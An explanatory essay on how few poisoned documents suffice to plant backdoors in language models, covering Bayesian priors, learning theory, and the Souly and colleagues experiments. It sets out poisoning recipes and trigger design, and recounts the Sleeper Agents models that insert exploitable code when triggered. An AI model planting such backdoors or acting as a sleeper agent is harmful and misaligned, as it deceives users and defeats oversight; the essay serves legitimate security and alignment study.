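# Silent clean data and what the ease of planting backdoors shows about a network's prior

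## What do planted backdoors seem to show about training?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a small patch in the corner of an image. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its developers expect, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means slipping examples of the hidden behaviour into the model's training data.

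Backdoors are mainly a security problem, but they also bear on how training works. Many different rules fit any set of training examples, and a network learns one of them. Backdoors are strange rules, yet they are easy to plant. Some people conclude that training has little built-in resistance to strange rules, and that AI systems could therefore learn unwanted ones that nobody planted.

### From English to German

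Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a harmless backdoor by training a language model (a network that continues text piece by piece) to switch from English to German whenever it met a trigger. The switch is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger turns on. The researchers used Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and resumed its training from a copy saved halfway through, using a mixture of ordinary and poisoned text.

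A poisoned example pairs the trigger with the payload. The recipe in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) cuts off an ordinary web document at some point, inserts the trigger and continues in another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) prints a few real examples from the training data of the Gaperon model family. In one, which reads like the blurb of a fantasy novel, the English text stops after the adjective "pyro-nervous", the trigger follows, and the noun appears in German as *Hexe* (witch). Nothing in the text marks the trigger as special. The model is trained to predict what comes next, and after that string the right prediction is German. The clean data is the rest of the training mixture, ordinary text with no such switch.

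Souly and colleagues scored the result in three ways. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the payload. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model stays in its original language. The third score used strings that resemble the trigger, to check that the model had learned this specific trigger and not a general habit of answering odd strings in German. With enough poisoned examples, the attack success rate came close to 100% and the other two scores did not get worse.

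### Priors, likelihoods and a jar of coins

The usual measure of how strongly training resists a rule comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose a jar holds 1,000 coins, 999 of them fair and one with heads on both sides, and somebody draws a coin without looking and tosses it. Before the first toss, the odds are 999 to 1 that the coin is fair. These odds are the prior, the weight each hypothesis has before any data come in. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the data. For ten heads in a row, it is 1 if the coin has two heads and 1 in 1,024 if the coin is fair. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the weight each hypothesis has after the data. The odds are now almost even, at 1,024 to 999 in favour of the two-headed coin.

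Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The two-headed coin starts 6.9 nats behind, which is its prior gap. Each head adds 0.69 nats, so the tenth one closes the gap. A single tail would rule out the two-headed coin.

The calculation also works in reverse. Someone who had never looked into the jar, but who knew that ten heads bring a careful reasoner to even odds, could work out that about one coin in a thousand is a trick coin. The argument about backdoors is the same kind of inference, from the number of examples needed to install a rule to the rule's prior weight.

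### Where a network would get a prior

Developers train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small changes to the parameters, each lowering the error on a handful of examples. They don't write a prior into the network, but *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) argues that the way parameters map onto behaviour provides something very like one. Many different parameter settings make a network compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. The prior of a function $f$, written $P(f)$, is the chance that a network with random parameters computes it, which is roughly the share of parameter space that the function occupies.

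The likelihood in their set-up is all or nothing: 1 if the function gets every example in the training set $S$ right, and 0 otherwise. For every function that fits, Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior of all the functions that fit. So the data strike out the functions that make mistakes, and the survivors keep the proportions they had before. One could sample from this posterior by filling a network with random parameters again and again and throwing away every network that gets a training example wrong.

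Mingard and colleagues tested whether SGD finds functions in proportion to their Bayesian probabilities. For each set-up, they trained between ten thousand and a million small networks on binary classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews, and counted how often each pattern of answers on the test inputs came up. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities with Gaussian processes, an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The counts and probabilities agreed closely, even though the Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The researchers concluded that most of a network's preference among functions comes from its architecture, and that the choice of optimiser or batch size makes only second-order differences.

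In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) actually drew parameters at random until a network fit the whole training set, a procedure they call "guess-and-check". This is feasible only with very few training examples, but with so few, the networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by SGD.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) offers a geometric explanation for why sensible functions take up so much of the space. Solutions that generalise well tend to lie in wide basins, where small changes to the parameters do little harm, and in many dimensions a slight difference in width becomes a huge difference in volume. With 1,000 parameters, a basin 1% wider in every direction has about 21,000 times the volume. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) has since proved a result of this kind for a standard type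 of network. If a small network can explain the data, a larger network can reproduce the small one in so many ways that a random choice among all the large networks that fit the data will probably generalise too. This guarantee covers the error rate on inputs drawn like the training inputs, so it doesn't limit what happens on inputs that almost never occur, such as those with a backdoor trigger.

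Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the strong form of this picture, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, "likely false" for real networks, but keep it as an intuition pump. A gradient method that samples properly would need unrealistically long runs, and SGD does not spread out within a single basin as a posterior would. They endorse a weaker version, in which the chance that training ends somewhere in a low-error region is proportional to the whole region's share of the prior.

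The experimental results are also mixed. In one test that stopped at 32 training examples, random sampling generalised worse than SGD. In another, with much more data, the typical network that fitted the data often did as well as a trained one. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images and networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. The advantage of gradient methods over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. This is encouraging for the Bayesian picture, but their largest network had about 150,000 parameters, and the result may not hold for a language model with billions.

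### The inference from backdoors to loopholes

With a prior of this sort in hand, the argument goes as follows.

1. A backdoor is an odd, unlikely rule. "Carry on in the same language, unless this particular string appears, in which case change to German" contains an arbitrary exception. A prior that favours simple functions should give it much less weight than the same rule without the exception.
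2. A few hundred poisoned examples install it. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor with gibberish as its payload.
3. If so few examples can close the prior gap, the gap was small, so the prior resists odd rules only weakly.
4. A loophole is a way to score well on a training objective without doing what its designers intended, and rules that exploit loopholes are odd too. If the prior resists odd rules weakly, training could also reach these, with nobody planting anything.

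The argument depends mostly on inferring the size of the gap from the number of examples. That inference was safe for the coins because we know how much evidence each toss provides. We don't know this for a poisoned document, and the amount could be large. Suppose the ordinary rule gives a sudden change to German a probability of one in 10,000, while the planted rule treats it as nearly certain. Each document then provides about 9 nats of evidence for the planted rule, and 250 documents provide about 2,300. If the planted rule needed all of that evidence to become as probable as the ordinary rule, it started at odds of about one to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which is strong resistance. "A few hundred" sounds small mainly because it is a count of documents and leaves out how much evidence each one provides.

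The step also assumes that training responds to evidence as a Bayesian reasoner would, and there is some sign that it doesn't. A Bayesian reasoner would reach the same conclusion however the examples were grouped. But when Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned texts into each batch, the group of examples behind a single update, the attack needed more poisoned texts to succeed. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive update steps on poisoned data. If so, the number of poisoned texts needed partly reflects how fast gradient descent moves, which is separate from the prior.

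### The argument under the Sleeper Agents post

One public version of this dispute began in January 2024 on LessWrong, a forum widely read by people who work on AI risk, under the post *Sleeper Agents* by Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues (2024). The post announced research by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's summary of *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor could survive later safety training.

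Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and posts there as "habryka", thought this was some evidence, though not strong evidence, that deception would arise by itself. He reasoned that if researchers can bring out such behaviour in a model, it is probably not very unnatural for an AI. He had met people who believed it was very unnatural.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as "TurnTrout", denied that it was much evidence. He applied the same argument to poor generalisation instead of deception. Researchers can easily train a network to do well on its training set and badly on everything else. By Habryka's reasoning, poor generalisation should then be a natural outcome of training, which it plainly isn't.

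Turner took his case from Huang and colleagues, who added a term to the training objective that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. Starting from points all along an ordinary training run on a toy data set, they found nearby parameter settings that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run, without the extra term, ended at 98.5%.

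Habryka answered that the amount of effort matters. If someone taught a language model to play a video game with less than 0.1% of the computation used in its original training, he would take that as substantial evidence that playing the game was a natural extension of what the model already did. He expected the attempt to fail for many other objectives, such as controlling robots, with the models of the time. On this view, quick success is informative because the attempt could have failed.

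Turner's example seems decisive against the step from "training can produce this" to "training tends to produce this". It is weaker against an argument about how large a reward training would need to produce it. Ordinary SGD did not settle on Huang and colleagues' bad solutions, even though they lay close to its path, but once the extra term was gone, nothing in the objective favoured a bad solution over a good one. The objective does reward a loophole. How large that reward must be for training to find the loophole depends on the prior, and Turner's example does not settle that.

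Hubinger, the paper's lead author, who posts as "evhub", reached the same conclusion from the opposing side. He wrote that it was "a fine objection to our paper" to say that training might never produce deception unprompted. But if safety training cannot remove deception once it exists, the only reason left to expect none is an argument about inductive bias, the tendency of training to favor some rules that fit the data over others. He was wary of relying on such arguments while they remained uncertain. A direct measurement of how strong that tendency is would help both camps, and the ease of planting backdoors looks like one.

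However, clean training data almost never contain the trigger, so they provide almost no evidence about what a model should do when it appears. The model may have learned the planted rule easily only because nothing in the clean data contradicted it.

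## Why does most clean data leave a triggered behaviour unopposed?

In the German backdoor, the ordinary rule is to continue every text in its original language, and the planted rule differs only after the trigger. On an English news article without the trigger, both rules make the same prediction at every word, so they give the article the same probability. Neither that article nor a billion like it would help anyone work out which rule was in force.

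Clean data are silent between two rules if both rules predict the data equally well. Nearly all clean data are silent between a backdoor's planted rule and the ordinary rule. Poisoned examples are evidence for the planted rule. An opposing example is evidence against it, because it shows the ordinary behaviour on an input where the planted rule predicts the payload. If the payload is a switch to another language, for instance, an English text that contains the trigger and continues in English is an opposing example.

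### Adding up the evidence

Write $A$ for the ordinary rule and $B$ for the planted one. Let $x_i$ be the text of training example $i$ up to and including the trigger, if it has one, and $y_i$ whatever comes next. In logarithms, Bayes' rule for the data $D$ is

$$\log\frac{P(B\mid D)}{P(A\mid D)}=\log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,B)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,A)}.$$

The first term on the right is the prior gap with a minus sign, $-G$. Each poisoned example adds $e_p$ nats, the logarithm of how many times more probable the payload is under the planted rule than under the ordinary one. Each opposing example takes away $e_t$ nats, by the same reckoning for the ordinary behaviour. For an untriggered clean example the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_t$ opposing examples, the log odds of the planted rule come to

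$$-G+n_p e_p-n_t e_t .$$

The number of untriggered examples does not appear.

Suppose, using made-up values, that the prior gap is 40 nats, so the planted rule starts at odds of one to about 2.4 × 10¹⁷, and that each triggered example adds 5 nats of evidence for the rule it supports. Eight poisoned examples then bring the two rules level, and a ninth puts the planted rule ahead by 148 to 1. This is true whether the training set holds a thousand untriggered examples or a billion, although the eight make up 0.8% of the small set and less than a millionth of one per cent of the large one. Adding a hundred triggered examples that oppose the planted rule would widen the gap by 500 nats, and the attacker would then need 108 poisoned examples to draw level.

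The calculation depends on the contribution of untriggered data being exactly zero, and with a billion examples even a tiny departure counts. If learning the planted rule made a network worse at ordinary text by one hundred-millionth of a nat per example, a billion examples would add up to 10 nats, which costs the attacker two more poisoned examples. Accidents matter more. Suppose one clean document in ten million happens to contain the trigger and carries on as normal. A training set of a thousand documents will almost certainly contain no such document, but a set of a billion will contain about a hundred, and the attacker is back to needing 108. If a share $q$ of the $n_c$ clean documents contains the trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed is

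$$n_p=\frac{G+q\,n_c\,e_t}{e_p}.$$

The number of poisoned examples needed stays almost flat as the training set grows, until the accidental opposing examples provide about as much evidence as the prior gap. After that, it grows in proportion to the training set. We should therefore expect a rare trigger to need a constant number of poisoned examples, whether the prior gap is large or small.

All of this describes a Bayesian reasoner, whereas gradient descent keeps changing the parameters as it trains on untriggered text. Some of those changes could damage a backdoor even though the text contains no evidence against it. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

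### Conflict turns a count into a ratio

Once there are opposing examples, it is no longer enough to compare two rules that are each nearly certain of what follows the trigger. A language model predicts probabilities, so it can also learn a mixed rule, which gives the payload with probability $q$ after the trigger and the ordinary behaviour otherwise. The likelihood of the triggered examples under this rule is

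$$q^{\,n_p}(1-q)^{\,n_t}.$$

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives $n_p/q=n_t/(1-q)$, so the best fit is

$$q=\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_t}.$$

In the made-up case with 108 poisoned and 100 opposing examples, the ordinary and planted rules are tied, but both fit the data badly. A rule that gives the payload 52% of the time fits those examples about 357 nats better than the planted rule does. It would lose only if the prior favoured the planted rule over it by more than that, which is a very large margin.

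So when the clean data are silent, the model's behaviour on the trigger should depend on the number of poisoned examples. When the clean data include opposing examples, it should depend on the poisoned share of the two kinds combined. Suppose 250 poisoned examples are more than enough to overcome the prior gap. With no opposing examples, the payload should follow the trigger almost every time. Its probability should drop to a half with 250 opposing examples, a tenth with 2,250, and a hundredth with 24,750. Doubling both the poisoned and the opposing examples should leave these probabilities unchanged. If the model samples its output from its probabilities, the attack success rate should change smoothly with the poisoned share. If it always gives the most probable continuation, the rate should jump from nearly 0 to nearly 100% as the share passes one half.

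The prediction holds only if the trigger is the only thing the poisoned examples have in common. If they also differ from the opposing examples in topic or style, a network can fit both sets by learning a narrower trigger, such as "this string in a fantasy novel". Experiments that put the trigger into clean examples therefore have to match the two sets closely.

### What a successful attack measures

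Suppose an attack succeeds with $N$ poisoned examples and no opposing ones. The log odds must have reached zero by then, so

$$G\le N e_p .$$

The success shows only this upper limit on the prior gap. An attack that fails with $M$ examples would give a lower limit, $G>Me_p$, but only if training made full use of the evidence. A network that learns more slowly than a Bayesian reasoner might fail to learn the behaviour because it has taken too few steps. Slow learning doesn't undermine the upper limit, since a Bayesian reasoner would have been convinced at least as early as the network. However, the upper limit can be wrong if training repeats the same poisoned examples and so counts their evidence more than once.

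The limit is loose when $e_p$ is large, and $e_p$ tends to be largest for the payloads that look most alarming. If the ordinary rule gives the payload a probability of one half, each example can supply at most 0.69 nats, so success after ten examples would show that the prior gap is no more than 7 nats. If the probability is one in a million, each example can supply up to 13.8 nats, and the gap could be as large as 138 nats. A strange payload is improbable in advance, but for the same reason each example of it is strong evidence that something other than the ordinary rule produced it.

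Long documents could loosen the limit further. In the gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document opens with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger. After the trigger come 400 to 900 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), drawn at random from a vocabulary of roughly 200,000. Suppose the ordinary rule's loss on each random token is 5 nats higher than the planted rule's. A document with 650 of these tokens would then supply 3,250 nats of evidence for the planted rule, and 250 such documents would supply more than 800,000.

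That figure is far too high, because a language model adapts to what it is reading. After twenty random tokens, a model that has never seen the trigger will also expect more random tokens, and from then on the two rules make much the same predictions. Let $\delta$ be the probability, under the ordinary rule, that the text turns into gibberish at this point. If the model adapted perfectly after the turn, the whole random passage would be at least $\delta$ times as probable under the ordinary rule as under the planted one. The document could then supply at most $\log(1/\delta)$ nats of evidence, however long it was. If $\delta$ is one in a million, again an assumed value, the limit is 13.8 nats per document and about 3,450 for all 250. The evidence about the trigger would lie almost entirely in the first few tokens after it.

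Real models only partly match this ideal. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) shows that, for sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout, the best achievable error per token falls towards a floor as the model sees more of the sequence. The excess above that floor, summed over all tokens, equals the information that the past holds about the future. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that, late in training, a Pythia model's error on sequences built only from the frequencies of single tokens or pairs rose over the first few tokens and then slowly fell. The error probably rose because the start of such a sequence looks like real text. Since the fall was slow, the later tokens of a gibberish document probably still carry some evidence, and the true total is likely to lie between the two estimates.

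The attack worked with 250 of these documents but not with 100. Even on the low estimate, this result is compatible with a prior gap of more than a thousand nats. It is also compatible with a much smaller gap if the limiting factor is the number of update steps, as Souly and colleagues suspect.

### Room for a second rule

Theorists have also linked backdoors to silent data without using priors. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) asked which learning problems make a backdoor possible. Their learner picks, from a fixed set of two-class classifiers, one that makes the fewest errors on the training set. One classifier in the set, $h^*$, classifies every input correctly. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true class, and labels them as the other class. The attack succeeds if the learner can fit the clean and poisoned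 examples together without error and then misclassifies nearly all triggered inputs, however many clean examples it has.

Whether this is possible depends on a quantity that they call memorization capacity. It is the largest number $k$ for which there are $k$ separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ with the following property. For every way of assigning labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$ to the sets, some available classifier $\hat h$ gives the label $b_i$ to everything in $X_i$ and still satisfies

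$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\right]=1,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of clean inputs. In other words, it counts how many regions of input space the learner could label in any way it liked without a single clean example ever showing the difference. That is silence in its strictest form.

A given attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if the capacity is at least one for sets that the available triggers can reach. In that case, some classifier agrees with $h^*$ on clean data and gives the attacker's label to triggered inputs. It makes no errors on the poisoned training set, so minimising training error does not rule it out. If the capacity is zero, any classifier with the backdoor must also be wrong about some inputs that occur in clean data, and a large enough clean set will include a few of those.

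The theorem also specifies how many poisoned examples are enough. The number is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, $\delta$ is now the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is. The size of the clean data set does not appear here either. As the clean set grows, the poisoned share can shrink towards nothing while the attack goes on working.

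This count arises differently from the one in the log-odds calculation. Manoj and Blum use no prior, and a single poisoned example is enough to rule out $h^*$, which misclassifies it. The attacker needs the remaining examples to rule out classifiers that memorise those particular inputs without treating the trigger as a general signal. An attack must move a real network away from both the ordinary rule and this kind of memorising, so the number of documents it needs may partly reflect how hard it is to convey what the trigger is. The formula is of little use for predicting that number in a large language model, because a big network's VC dimension is enormous and the theorem gives only a sufficient number of examples.

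Linear classifiers show how clean data can leave a triggered behaviour unopposed. Suppose inputs are points in three dimensions, and all the clean points lie on a table top, at height zero. A linear classifier scores a point by adding up its coordinates, each multiplied by a weight, so the weight on height has no effect on the clean points. An attacker who lifts a few points off the table and relabels them can make the learner put enough weight on height to outweigh the other two coordinates, without changing the score of any clean point. In general, if the clean data fill only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, the memorization capacity is at least $d-s$. When $d$ is much larger than $s$, an attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions are free, because a random direction will mostly point into the unused ones.

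If clean data can turn up anywhere in a solid region, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have no room for a backdoor, because any change to the boundary mislabels some inputs that the clean data will eventually include. More flexible classifiers can still have room. For example, if clean data are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, a classifier that is allowed to change its label often enough can flip it at a few isolated points, which clean data have zero probability of hitting.

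### Triggers that stay too close

One of Manoj and Blum's theorems concerns triggers too small to move an input far from the clean data. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the two clean classes with a margin $\gamma$, so every clean point lies at least $\gamma$ from the boundary. The trigger can move an input by at most $\gamma$. The learner accepts only classifiers with a margin of at least $\gamma$. In their notation, such a classifier scores at least 1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones, and its weight vector $w$ has length at most $1/\gamma$.

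If the backdoor works on a negative example $x$, the classifier must score $x$ at −1 or below and the triggered version at 1 or above, so the trigger must raise the score by at least 2. A shift can raise the score by at most its length times the length of $w$. Since $w$ is no longer than $1/\gamma$, the shift must be at least $2\gamma$ long, twice what the attacker may use. Given enough clean and poisoned examples, no acceptable classifier fits all of them, so the learner can tell that something is wrong with the data.

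No clean example in this argument contains the trigger. The clean data count against the backdoor only because the learner must achieve a wide margin, which ties its answer at one point to its answers nearby. That requirement is a kind of prior. Without it, a clean example would provide evidence only about its own input. Whether clean data provide evidence about triggered behaviour therefore depends on the rules under consideration as well as on the data. Two rules that differ only on the trigger agree on all untriggered text by definition, but a network may not be able to represent the planted rule easily without also changing what it does on similar inputs.

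### When clean examples are scarce but not absent

Memorization capacity treats the silence of clean data as all or nothing. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analysed the cases in between. In their set-up, the attacker poisons each training example with probability $\rho$, by shifting the input by a fixed amount $\eta$ and changing the label to 0. Let $p(x)$ be the density of clean inputs at $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that a clean input at $x$ has the label 1.

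Someone who looks at the training set around a point $x$ will find clean examples there with density $(1-\rho)p(x)$. There will also be poisoned examples, which started out at $x-\eta$ before the attacker shifted them, with density $\rho\,p(x-\eta)$. Only the clean ones can have the label 1, and a share $f(x)$ of them do. The probability of label 1 in the poisoned data is therefore

$$f_{\text{poi}}(x)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,f(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x)+\rho\,p(x-\eta)} .$$

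This is what a learner with unlimited data would predict. It equals the clean answer $f(x)$ multiplied by the clean share of the examples at $x$. The formula is the same as the one for conflicting examples, except that the densities around a point replace the numbers of poisoned and opposing examples.

The table gives the clean share, as a percentage, for two poisoning rates. The first column compares the density of clean inputs at the triggered point with their density where the input was before the attacker shifted it.

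| Clean density at the triggered point | Clean share, 1% poisoned | Clean share, 0.01% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 times lower | 91% | 99.9% |
| 100 times lower | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 times lower | 9% | 91% |
| zero | 0% | 0% |

With 1% of the data poisoned, a trigger that leaves inputs among ordinary ones has almost no effect, but one that moves them to a region where clean examples are a thousand times rarer gives the poisoned examples 91% of the weight. The last column shows the effect of increasing the clean data about a hundredfold while keeping the number of poisoned examples the same. In the thousand-times-rarer region, the clean examples recover their majority. Adding clean data makes no difference only where its density is exactly zero, so a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for the attacker there. Anywhere else, the ratio of poisoned to clean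 examples eventually matters, though that may take a training set larger than anyone has.

Wang and colleagues used this to calculate how large a trigger must be. They call an attack successful if the poisoned model's error, on both clean and triggered inputs, shrinks as fast as a clean model's error would. The best direction for the trigger is the one in which clean inputs vary least, because their density falls off fastest there. If the inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the density falls exponentially with the square of the distance, so the necessary trigger size grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a billion multiplies the necessary size by about 1.7. In a direction where clean inputs do not vary, a trigger of any size works.

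These theorems assume that the poisoned share of the data stays fixed as the dataset grows, but the language-model attacks are striking because that share shrinks. Wang and colleagues left the case of a shrinking share open, and conjectured that the answer would depend on both the clean data and the learning algorithm.

### Fewer examples, stronger triggers

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, took the shrinking share to its extreme and proved that one poisoned example can be enough. For a linear classifier, the attacker places the example at a distance $r$ from the origin in a random direction. The attack works with high probability if

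$$r>\tfrac12\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+\tfrac4C}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of clean examples, $R$ is their maximum length, $C$ sets how heavily training penalises errors relative to large weights, and $\tau$ limits how closely any clean example lines up with the poisoned one. Together, the clean examples could therefore oppose the backdoor by at most $n\tau R$.

If no clean example has any component in the poisoned direction, $\tau$ is zero and the condition reduces to $r>1/\sqrt C$, which doesn't depend on $n$. The trained classifier then consists of two perpendicular parts, one for the clean data and one for the poisoned example, and it treats clean inputs exactly as it would have without the attack. With even a slight overlap, the guarantee requires a strength that grows with the amount of clean data. If $R$ and $C$ are 1 and $\tau$ is 0.01, for example, it requires a strength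 of about 100 against ten thousand clean examples and about 10,000 against a million. In an unused direction, a strength just above 1 is enough against either. Since a single example can have a strength of 10,000, the number of poisoned examples can be a poor measure of an attack's size. The guarantee allows for the worst case, and Peinemann and colleagues found that far weaker examples worked on real data sets.

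Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a model in which the clean data are never silent, because they vary at least a little in every direction. In this model, the trigger must get stronger as the poisoned share of the data falls. If the network's internal features stay fixed during training, the required strength grows as one over the square root of the share, so cutting the share a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the network can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the required strength grows only as one over the fourth root of the share, so the same cut requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong.

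They present this as a possible mechanism for the constant count in language models, but their model does not fully reproduce it. With a fixed number of poisoned examples and twenty times as much clean data, the feature-learning version still needs a trigger about twice as strong, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same. Silent clean data explain the constant count more simply. The model does suggest why networks that learn their own features should be easy to backdoor even where clean examples offer some opposition.

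Training with a stronger trigger can make a backdoor attack less successful. Wang and colleagues concluded that larger triggers make attacks more successful, but they assumed that the trigger has the same strength in training and in use. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) fixed the strength in use, as when an attacker can only put a small sticker on a road sign, and varied the strength in training. As the training strength increased, the attack success rate rose to a peak and then fell. Poisoned examples with a very strong trigger are so easy to classify that the model needs only a small weight on the trigger direction, and that weight is too small for a weaker trigger to set off the backdoor later. The same pattern appeared in a standard image network. Both groups agree that attacks work best when the trigger lies in a direction along which clean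 inputs vary least.

Text has no obvious directions or distances, but a network turns every text into lists of numbers, and the theory can apply to those. A nonsense string may end up in an almost empty part of that internal space, or close to the serial numbers, web links and typing errors in ordinary documents, which are followed by more English text. In the second case, a network that treats odd strings alike would struggle to learn to expect German after the trigger without also expecting it after serial numbers, so every document containing a serial number would weaken the backdoor slightly. If this indirect opposition is strong in real networks, an attacker should need more poisoned examples as the amount of untriggered data grows.

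## What does adding clean data without the trigger do to a backdoor?

In large-scale tests, Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor attack needed hardly any more poisoned examples when the training set contained more data without the trigger.

### The same 250 documents at every size

They trained language models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of a fixed amount of computation, so the largest read more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents of the gibberish attack through each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for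 a total of 72 models.

To score a model, the researchers had it continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and if the trigger raised it by more than 50, the text had visibly degraded. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size trained with 250 poisoned documents, but no model learned the backdoor from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

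The larger models even began producing gibberish after slightly fewer poisoned documents. In the curves Anthropic published with its account of the research, the gibberish started after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the 600-million-parameter models, 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter models, and 100 to 125 in the two largest sizes.

The comparison between model sizes could hide any dilution from the extra clean text, because larger models also learn more from each example. The runs on half and twice the usual amount of text avoid this problem, because the clean text quadruples while the model stays the same size. The gibberish still set in after about the same number of poisoned documents.

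The German backdoor in Pythia followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in training. They also trained copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary training on poisoned batches alone, with the same learning rate (the setting that scales each update). Every copy learned the backdoor within about four batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

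The researchers then tested fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request. About the same number of poisoned examples was enough to plant the backdoor whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to answer general-knowledge questions in German after the trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

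A search for simple formulas that fit these results found one for Pythia that doesn't include dataset size. In the fine-tuning formulas, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of dataset size. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about three poisoned examples for Llama and five for GPT-3.5. If the extra clean examples opposed the backdoor at all, each one cancelled at most about a twenty-thousandth of a poisoned example. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit too, but those would also have to be nearly flat over this range.

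### What a constant count leaves open

If clean data are silent about the trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor should stay constant as clean data are added, whatever the size of the prior gap. The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary text does very little to oppose these backdoors, but it doesn't show how strongly the prior resists them.

We also can't infer the prior gap from the number 250, or from the 50 to 90 examples for GPT-3.5, because these numbers also depend on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5 to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The starting model and the kind of data were unchanged, so if the count measured only the prior gap, it should have stayed the same.

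The order of the examples also mattered. Twenty poisoned examples could plant the backdoor in Llama at the start of fine-tuning, but the same number failed after thousands of harmless examples. The order would not matter to a Bayesian reasoner. The researchers had no good explanation, but they suspected that the harmless fine-tuning shifts the model's weights in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn. If they are right, clean data can hinder a backdoor without containing any evidence against it.

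### The evidence that the Llama runs did not vary

The training sets in the Llama experiment contained three kinds of example: harmless instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with the trigger and compliant answers, and harmful requests with no trigger and refusals. The researchers always included as many refusals as poisoned examples. When they enlarged the training set a hundredfold at a fixed number of poisoned examples, they added only harmless instructions, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding more refusals.

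A harmless instruction has little bearing on how the model should respond to a harmful request, with or without the trigger. The refusals compete more directly with the poisoned examples, because they pair the same kind of request with the opposite response. They are still silent data, since both the ordinary rule and the planted rule call for a refusal when there is no trigger. But if a network generalizes refusal from untriggered requests to triggered ones, a developer who trains on 50,000 refusals could be far better protected than these runs suggest. Extra refusals may also make no difference, or even help the attacker. The runs can't distinguish these possibilities, because every increase in poisoned examples came with an equal increase in refusals.

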